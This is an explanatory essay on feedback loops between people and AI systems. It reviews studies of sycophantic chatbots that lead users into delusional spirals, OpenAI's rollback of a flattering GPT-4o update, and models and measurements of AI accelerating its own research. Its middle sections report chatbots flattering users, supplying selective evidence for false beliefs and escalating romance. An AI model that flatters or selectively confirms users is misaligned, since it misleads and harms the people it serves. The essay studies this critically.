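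On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches. Qiu and colleagues also tried five other combinations of measures and data. They consider the support strong for the GPT-4 switch and the earlier GPT-3.5 switch, but ambiguous for the later GPT-3.5 switch, where three of the other results showed no clear change and one leaned towards more diversity. Over the whole year, diversity in moral, political and religious concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

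A change in who was using the site could produce such results even if nobody's ideas changed. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, date, language and other factors. All six estimates of the effect of a model switch were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Even a clear kink would be weak evidence for the loop. It would show that people wrote differently after the model changed, but that could happen because the new model was better at certain tasks and attracted more questions about them. To show feedback, researchers would also have to establish that the new model had learned from the changes its predecessor caused in users, and the WildChat data do not cover training. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why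 diversity fell. They suggest a randomised experiment, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people but not others.

### Spiralling within one conversation

Beliefs can also reinforce themselves within a single conversation, without the chatbot being retrained. By early 2026 the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of what people call AI psychosis or delusional spiralling, in which long exchanges with a chatbot left someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. In one case, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to think he was living in a false universe.

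Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. She starts out undecided about a factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then reports one piece of evidence. An impartial answer is a fact picked at random, which supports the correct side 60% of the time. A sycophantic answer is whichever claim, true or false, best supports the opinion she just stated. The user assumes every answer is impartial.

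Each answer multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received twelve more answers for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy and counted how often this happened. The model's rules also give the risk for a conversation of unlimited length:

| Share of sycophantic answers | Risk of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood |
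|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 50% |

The risk rises smoothly with sycophancy, and the simulations show the same pattern. But in individual conversations at a sycophancy rate of 80%, some simulated users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending on which way their first few exchanges happened to go.

This model has a threshold at a sycophancy rate of one in six. Below it, the impartial answers eventually correct even a user who is convinced of the falsehood, but above it she hears more support for her error than opposition to it and may never give it up. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% in the table crosses this threshold, yet the risk only rises from 3% to 9%, because chance determines which users become convinced enough to be trapped. A company that tracked average harm among its users would therefore see a gradual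 increase, even if the change in a particular user's outlook was rapid and lasting.

A false belief also takes longer to undo than to form. A sycophantic chatbot can take a user from undecided to 99% sure of a falsehood in twelve rounds. If an impartial chatbot then took over, and its answers supported the truth 20 percentage points more often than the falsehood, the user would need about 60 rounds on average to become undecided again.

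Chandra and colleagues built a comparison chatbot to separate the effect of feedback from that of misinformation alone. It made up answers at random, regardless of what the user believed. Its errors could mislead her, but her growing belief could not cause more of them, so the feedback loop was open. At every rate tested, this chatbot caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one. In conversations of unlimited length, with half the answers unreliable, the risk of a spiral is 9% with the random chatbot and 31% with the sycophantic one.

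They also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not stop them, because it could still choose the facts that suited the user. The risk fell much further when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much. It was still above the baseline when 10% to 50% of answers were sycophantic, but declined at rates of 60% or more because the flattery was easy to spot. Combining the remedies was not the best option for an informed user, since selected truths gave her fewer signs of flattery than inventions did.

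The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and she can't end the conversation. A stronger initial belief in the truth would lower all the rates, though Chandra and colleagues report that it does not change the pattern. The simulation shows that a spiral can occur without faulty reasoning, but its percentages are not estimates for real users.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result in a different way and add a test with people. They prove that if a chatbot offers examples that fit what its user already thinks, each user becomes more certain while the average belief across all users does not change. A survey that compared only the averages before and after would miss the effect.

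In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and received another set from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. When the sets were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people using a chatbot instructed to flatter. However, the chatbot was the only source of examples, which makes such an effect more likely.

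### The chat logs of nineteen people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations. The messages came from nineteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them, though in some cases their families provided the logs. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project. One of the nineteen had died by suicide. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

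The researchers defined 28 labels for the content of messages and had another language model apply them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and over a third attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Some statements seemed to prompt similar ones in reply. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages, but this may be either because romance prolonged them or because the most absorbed users were also the most romantic.

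In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the order of messages in the logs of the same nineteen people. They wanted to test whether user and chatbot reinforce each other, as Dohnány and colleagues claim, or whether the chatbot merely echoes a person who would have become deluded anyway. Their statistical model estimates how much a delusional message from either party raises the chance of later ones from each of them, and how quickly this influence fades.

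A version of the model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on people. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, with half the effect gone in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was nearly three times as large as any other influence, and it stayed raised for up to 17 of the chatbot's messages.

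A language model rereads the conversation before each reply, so starting a new conversation would cut this path, but only if nothing carries over. One of Moore and colleagues' participants got the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, and pasted it into one conversation after another. A memory feature can do the same without any effort from the user. OpenAI has seen cases where memory worsened the effects of sycophancy, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

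The order of events is weaker evidence than an experiment, since something outside the conversation, such as a run of sleepless nights, could influence both parties' messages. The sample consists of people who were harmed, with no comparison group of heavy users who were not. The labels are also uncertain, because human raters agreed only moderately with one another and with the labelling model. Mehta and colleagues found influence in both directions, which makes a loop, but did not calculate whether its gain exceeded one. They mention conversations that began as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief, which is closer to drift than to abrupt change.

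### How much of an AI's bias people take over

The gain of such a loop is the factor by which the AI multiplies people's bias, times the fraction of the AI's bias that people adopt. In the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, the network multiplied the bias in its training data by five, while the people who saw its answers adopted only 0.4 of the network's bias on average and 0.7 by the end. All the amplification therefore happened in the network. Another network, trained on nearly accurate labels, only reproduced the bias in its data. If people had adopted the same fraction of that network's bias, the loop would have reduced the bias.

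People adopted much less of the algorithm's bias in another of the researchers' experiments, which used moving dots. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots was moving to the right, while an algorithm overestimated it by 25 points. Their estimates rose by about two points over 30 trials, and by five in a longer follow-up. They did not notice how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, and believed that an accurate one had influenced them more, although both had shifted their judgements equally. This is a problem for remedies that rely on users to discount a chatbot's bias.

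The researchers also varied what they told people about their partner, which comes close to varying λ₂, the users' trust in the AI. In the face task, people changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 17% when they believed the same AI was a person. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with real people, but in 32% when they believed those people were an AI. In another experiment, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often chose a White man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's.

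#### Advice that pulled people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general spiral. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, giving to strangers and forecasting share prices. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot while others did not.

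In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than such people did without a chat. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the two sides to move apart. When the chatbot was told to flatter more, it brought people's views together less, but it still did not move them further apart.

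This is negative feedback on people's initial leanings. The chatbot slanted its advice but also gave people facts and counterarguments they had not considered, and they moved closer together when it gave more of these. That may explain the contrast with the number-guessing experiment, in which the default chatbot offered little besides confirmation. The choice of comparison group also matters. The study of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a non-flattering one, so it does not show how users of either would have compared with people who used no AI. However, Conlon and Schwardmann studied brief chats about unfamiliar tasks, which provide little evidence about weeks of conversation on a subject that absorbs someone.

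*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People's certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one. However, they increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them.

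The chatbots in this study kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the feedback path that dominated the nineteen people's logs was broken between conversations. The results suggest a less direct danger. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were somewhat less satisfied with their contacts with real people, rating them 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the neutral group. They also turned to the chatbot for advice almost as readily as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with others, but in a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem with anyone else. Friends who disagree provide negative feedback. If people discussed their problems with friends less, that damping would weaken even if the chatbot became no more persuasive.

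The two studies also bear on whether demand pushes companies towards flattery. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already flattering. People may want validation only up to a point. If so, a company that trained its chatbot on ratings would make it more flattering at first, but the flattery would then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann also put their questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

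### OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of a company closing a feedback loop by training a model on its users' approval. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The update included a reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI thinks the changes together may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

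The episode resembles the case in which stable parts form an unstable whole, but OpenAI's account does not show that the feedback loop had become self-amplifying. The company trained the model once on the new mix of rewards and released it, so a single training run with badly weighted rewards could have caused the flattery without the loop repeating.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, but not whether they regretted the advice a month later, which is the judgement that could have corrected the model. The trial before release had the same weakness, since it measured whether users liked the new version.

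OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch, treating problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, and acting on testers' misgivings even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before everyone else. The tests give the company information that the ratings lack, and the early trials limit how many people are in the feedback loop before anyone has seen how the loop behaves.

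The software showed no hysteresis, because restoring the old model undid the change. OpenAI did not report whether people who had used the flattering version also returned to their earlier beliefs.

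## Feedback between AI systems and AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. A better system can take on more of this work. On its own, this feedback would make each generation of AI arrive sooner than the last. But research gets harder as it advances, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on which effect is stronger.

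Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reduces this balance to one number. His model follows AI capability x, which rises as a fixed set of tasks becomes cheaper to complete:

x′(t) = r·f(x(t))·exp(Φ(x(t − τ)))

Here r is the baseline pace of research, which depends on staff, money and computing power. The function f falls as x rises, because further progress gets harder. The last factor is how many times faster research goes with AI's help. It depends on capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement takes that long to become a better research tool.

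Now suppose capability rises by a small amount d. If researchers could use everything the better AI offered, its help would multiply their productivity by exp(a·d), where a is the gain. Only a share χ of that gain survives the development process, since some ideas fail their tests and others wait for computing time that nobody can spare. Meanwhile the remaining problems are harder, which multiplies productivity by exp(−σ·d), where σ is the rate of hardening. The net effect is exp((χa − σ)·d), so research speeds up if χa is larger than σ, or equivalently if

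R = χa/σ

is above one. Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, and it plays the part of the loop gain.

With invented values of 6 for a, 0.5 for χ and 2 for σ, R is 1.5. A rise of 0.1 in capability then increases productivity by 35% through AI's help and reduces it by 18% through hardening, so research becomes about 11% faster. If only a quarter of the gain survived (χ = 0.25), R would be 0.75 and the same rise in capability would make research 5% slower.

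The share χ can be high in a laboratory where people review everything efficiently, and low in a fully automated one whose output mostly fails its tests. It therefore does not measure how much human involvement has declined.

### Fast progress below the threshold

Extra effort speeds up research without moving the threshold. Suppose capability is slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by an amount ξ. While conditions stay roughly constant, this lead changes at the rate

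ξ′(t) = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t − τ)

where v is the current pace of progress. Hiring people or buying chips raises v, but v multiplies the damping and the feedback equally, so it has no influence on which of them wins. A rich laboratory could double its pace and still have an R of 0.8, while a poor one made slow progress with an R of 1.2. This is exact only in the simple model. In practice, more computing power might also raise χ by letting researchers test more of the AI's ideas.

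Crossing the threshold changes little at first, because the growth rate of the lead passes smoothly through zero. The table shows how long a small lead takes to double when a development cycle lasts half a year. The baseline uses the pace and hardness that Burtsev assumes for today.

| R | Baseline pace | Ten times the pace | Unlimited pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 87 years | 12 years | 3.6 years |
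| 1.5 | 18 years | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 9 years | 1.4 years | 6 months |

At an R of 1.1 and the baseline pace, an observer would see ordinary progress for decades. The last column shows the limit that the development cycle sets. A lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however fast the research, because an improvement has to be part of a finished system before it can help build the next one.

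A group of laboratories can also have an R above one when each laboratory's own R is below one. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at any of them also raises productivity at each of the others, with a strength of 0.2. If all three gain the same small lead, each gets back 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 times that lead. The spectral radius of the network is then 1.1, the same as for the overconfident user and her agreeable chatbot. Improvements spread between real laboratories through papers, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to one another's models. A company that measured only its own loop could therefore accurately report an R below one even if the network's R were above one.

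Burtsev compares three imaginary networks: closed laboratories that share little, an open community that works with 20% less effort but shares a great deal, and rival blocs that put in 20% more effort and share unevenly. The rival blocs reach human-level AI first, after 9.0 years. The open community is the fastest to get from human-level to far superhuman AI, taking 2.8 years, compared with 4.4 for the rival blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories. He also gives each network a different development cycle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness.

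### From 72 years to less than half a year

Burtsev's main scenarios follow a single developer. Capability x runs from 0 today to 1, where the current approach to AI is exhausted. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning far better performance on those tasks, at 0.8. Hardening rises as 2/(1 − x). The surviving share χ starts at one half and climbs towards one as the AI improves. The scenarios differ only in the gain a.

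| Gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev assumed the gain values, picking them to display different kinds of behaviour. He says that no direct estimates constrain the gain, the shape of the hardening curve or the rise of χ. He also assumed that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, because surveys of researchers had put it around 2050. The 72 years follow from that figure and the hardening curve he chose.

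In the row with a gain of 3, R is above one only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the loop is back below the threshold well before AGI. The interval from AGI to ASI still shrinks from 72 years to 12, because AI's accumulated help keeps multiplying the pace of research even when each further step adds less help than hardening takes away. A society could therefore see that interval shrink sixfold while the loop was damping every disturbance.

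With a gain of 15, the interval between AGI and ASI is shorter than the half-year development cycle, so researchers would do all the work in that interval with AI tools that predate AGI.

None of this is a fold-type jump, because the model has no second stable state to move to. The interval shrinks gradually as the gain rises, with no break at a gain of about 2.8, where R first reaches one. The amplification ends on its own because hardening grows without limit as x approaches 1. A new architecture or training method could extend the range and start another episode, so progress might come in several bursts.

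### An economic version of the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, it happens when the product of these responses is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find
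- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms

If Burtsev's x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this product equals R. The economists' version is useful because numerical values are available for some of its terms.

They set the return to research at one, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of computing power has added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. That makes the last response about 6.5. The product then exceeds one if each index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

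The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated their speed-up at about fourfold. That works out to 9% per point over the 16 points, which gives a product of about 0.56.

This result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, that would lower the required figure from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%, and reverse the result. Other corrections would have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed,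 since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. An average over 16 points would also hide a recent rise in the response, which they believe has been increasing.

The survey is weak evidence in any case. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in a risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

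Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that past improvements in algorithms do not by themselves make further improvements easy enough to sustain acceleration. Sustained acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's contribution to research or from money.

In the money loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 that such a system accelerates by itself when the spectral radius of all its loops together exceeds one. If the research loop supplied 0.56, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44. By the formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, a 7% rise in a developer's budget for each index point would be enough, through training compute alone. They have not yet estimated the actual rise. The money loop is slower than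 the one through algorithms because it requires building data centres.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI may get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at work that is hard to check. Or it may speed up only one part of model training. If training consists of two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and can barely fall further unless the other step also improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

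### Does computing power limit the loop?

A laboratory that could run an unlimited number of AI systems as researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. People disagree about how much additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and learn from small ones. But if every promising idea eventually needs a test close to the size of the largest models, additional researchers will spend their time waiting for chips.

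Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Computing power and labour can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above one, but each is of limited use without the other if it is below one.

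Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same 27 observations, depending on how they measured computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so each full-scale experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

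If the elasticity is low and the stock of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion would require each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier by itself. If improvements did that, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If the elasticity is high, an explosion becomes possible as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

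Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the regression changed its result, which should not have happened.

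Computing power can also limit the loop because some algorithms help much only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress came from such algorithms. If so, a sudden supply of better algorithms would be of limited use until companies had built the data centres to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found these algorithms because they were looking for them, and might find ones that work at smaller scale if chips became scarce.

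Burtsev treats chips as a limit, separate from R, on which capabilities a company can deploy. He assumes that ASI needs a hundred times the computing power of AGI. If developers have eight times what AGI needs when they reach it, the limit never takes effect. If they have twice as much, it delays ASI, and if they have three quarters as much, it delays both. A shortage of experiments would instead lower R itself, by reducing the gain or the surviving share.

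### Measurements from inside the companies

In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the agents had finished their tasks instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, a batch of such tasks would have gone 1.3 times as fast in March as without agents, and 1.9 times as fast in October.

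These figures are relevant to the gain a because they show stronger models doing more research work. To estimate a from them, OpenAI would have to show how much capability rose between March and October and how much that rise sped up the research. Research also includes more than two-to-four-hour tasks. Choosing which question to pursue, for example, may take much longer and matter more.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). This unevenness matters for χ because, if improvements pass through a stage where agents mostly fail, people have to do that stage, and gains from other stages have to wait for them.

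Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers, measured at list prices, has recently followed that trend. Spending on agents is an input to research, and it could double every month even while the returns to it fell.

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an analysis of this figure, Kwa, a METR researcher, considers what would happen if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck. If such work took half of everyone's time and each line of code required a fixed amount of it, faster coding could at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work is not such a strict limit or that the extra code is worth less. As an example of the latter, one reader said that easier coding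 had let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the broadest measurement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

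Outsiders cannot check that last number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

If METR is right, AI currently multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. In Burtsev's equation this is the factor exp(Φ), the total help that AI gives. R depends on how quickly that help grows with capability and how quickly research gets harder, so one measurement of the total is not enough to calculate R. If R were above one, progress would accelerate even without additional people and chips. Anthropic kept adding both, so its acceleration does not show that this would happen.

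#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers are working. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If AI roughly doubled the rate of overall progress without speeding up the growth of training compute, algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up might be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

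The agreement is suggestive, but the squaring step assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. At an elasticity near zero, no increase in labour alone could have doubled progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that computing power has not been a strict limit so far. Computing power could still become one, since a shortage of experiments matters more as labour grows.

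The staff figures also suggest that the earlier calculation could quickly go out of date. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed the 15% threshold if the models gained fewer than about seven index points over the same period. But METR's doubts about surveys apply to both figures, and the seven-point limit would be lower because labour is only part of research effort.

### Forecasts for 2027

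In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's February 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update brought the dates only slightly closer.

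METR's report changed their view much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

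They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, extended | Late 2027 |
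| Staff reports of how much faster they work, extended | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either source would shift several rows at once. They also make different assumptions about the feedback loop. The straight-line method assumes that automation brings no further acceleration, and it still gives 2027. The forecast therefore does not depend on R being above one, and its coming true would not show that R was above one.

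The method based on help per index point corresponds most closely to a term in Burtsev's model, χa. Lifland and colleagues reason that each point must recently have added more help than the one before, and they extend that trend, so in his terms they assume that χa is rising. An additional version of their full model assumes that AI's help was 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, and it gives later dates than using the 1.7-fold figure alone. Those figures imply that help grew by a factor of about 1.42 in six months. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the capability gained over the same months would give a rough estimate of χa, but estimating R would also require the rate of hardening.

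### The terms nobody has measured

The data on hardening are better, because researchers can compare past growth in algorithmic efficiency with past growth in research inputs. But estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and reliable figures for training compute after 2024 are scarce. Nobody has published a direct measurement of χ, or of how much one laboratory's improvements raise productivity at another. Without a measurement of this effect between laboratories, the network's R would be unknown even if every company's R were known accurately.

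In a note on their paper, Cunningham and Whitfill of METR (2026) say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They list reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test of the computing dispute would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing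 power, and with both.

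## Does closing a loop make abrupt change likely?

The argument that closed loops between people and AI systems will bring abrupt change has five premises:

1. People and AI systems are forming more and more closed loops.
2. Loop gain rises as AI becomes more capable, more trusted and faster.
3. Such loops have thresholds.
4. Crossing a threshold produces a jump and not a smooth change.
5. People will notice too late to reverse it.

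The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion only 33%. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend much of the argument. They say that AI systems are prone to self-reinforcing loops with people, that they gain abilities suddenly, much as water freezes, and that people may notice their dangers only when it is too late to act. However, the comparison with freezing is about what a model can do, not how a loop behaves.

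### More loops, and stronger ones

Feedback loops between people and AI systems seem to be multiplying. Besides chatbots and recommendations, Kolt and colleagues mention algorithms that influence the house prices they later have to predict, and workers who are hired to label training data but use another model to do it. But we can't tell from the number of loops whether they amplify errors. Training on AI-generated text, for example, can degrade a model, yet it was also central to building reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

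The premise about gain combines trust, speed and capability, which work differently. More trust directly raises the gain because people adopt more of an AI's output. More speed shortens the loop delay but doesn't change the gain. Greater capability can raise or lower the gain, because a better model contributes more to AI research, but a more accurate one has less bias to pass on to its users.

Competition is one reason to expect stronger loops. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies that let AI decide will outcompete those that keep strict human oversight. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more attractive.

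In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect institutions to slow such change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly without escaping human control. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from the spread of those products through society. In safety-critical work, they argue, this spread lags technical capability by decades because organisations and regulators limit its speed. In the subtitle of a related post, they deny that any "capability threshold" will "lead to sudden impacts".

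Their argument is strongest for places like hospitals and courts. An institution that tests each change and rejects the bad ones lowers the loop's gain as well as lengthening its delay. But a conversation with a chatbot passes through no institutions, and AI research passes through few because it takes place inside companies that can adopt their own tools immediately. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerns a loop inside such a company. Regulation can also favour adoption. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

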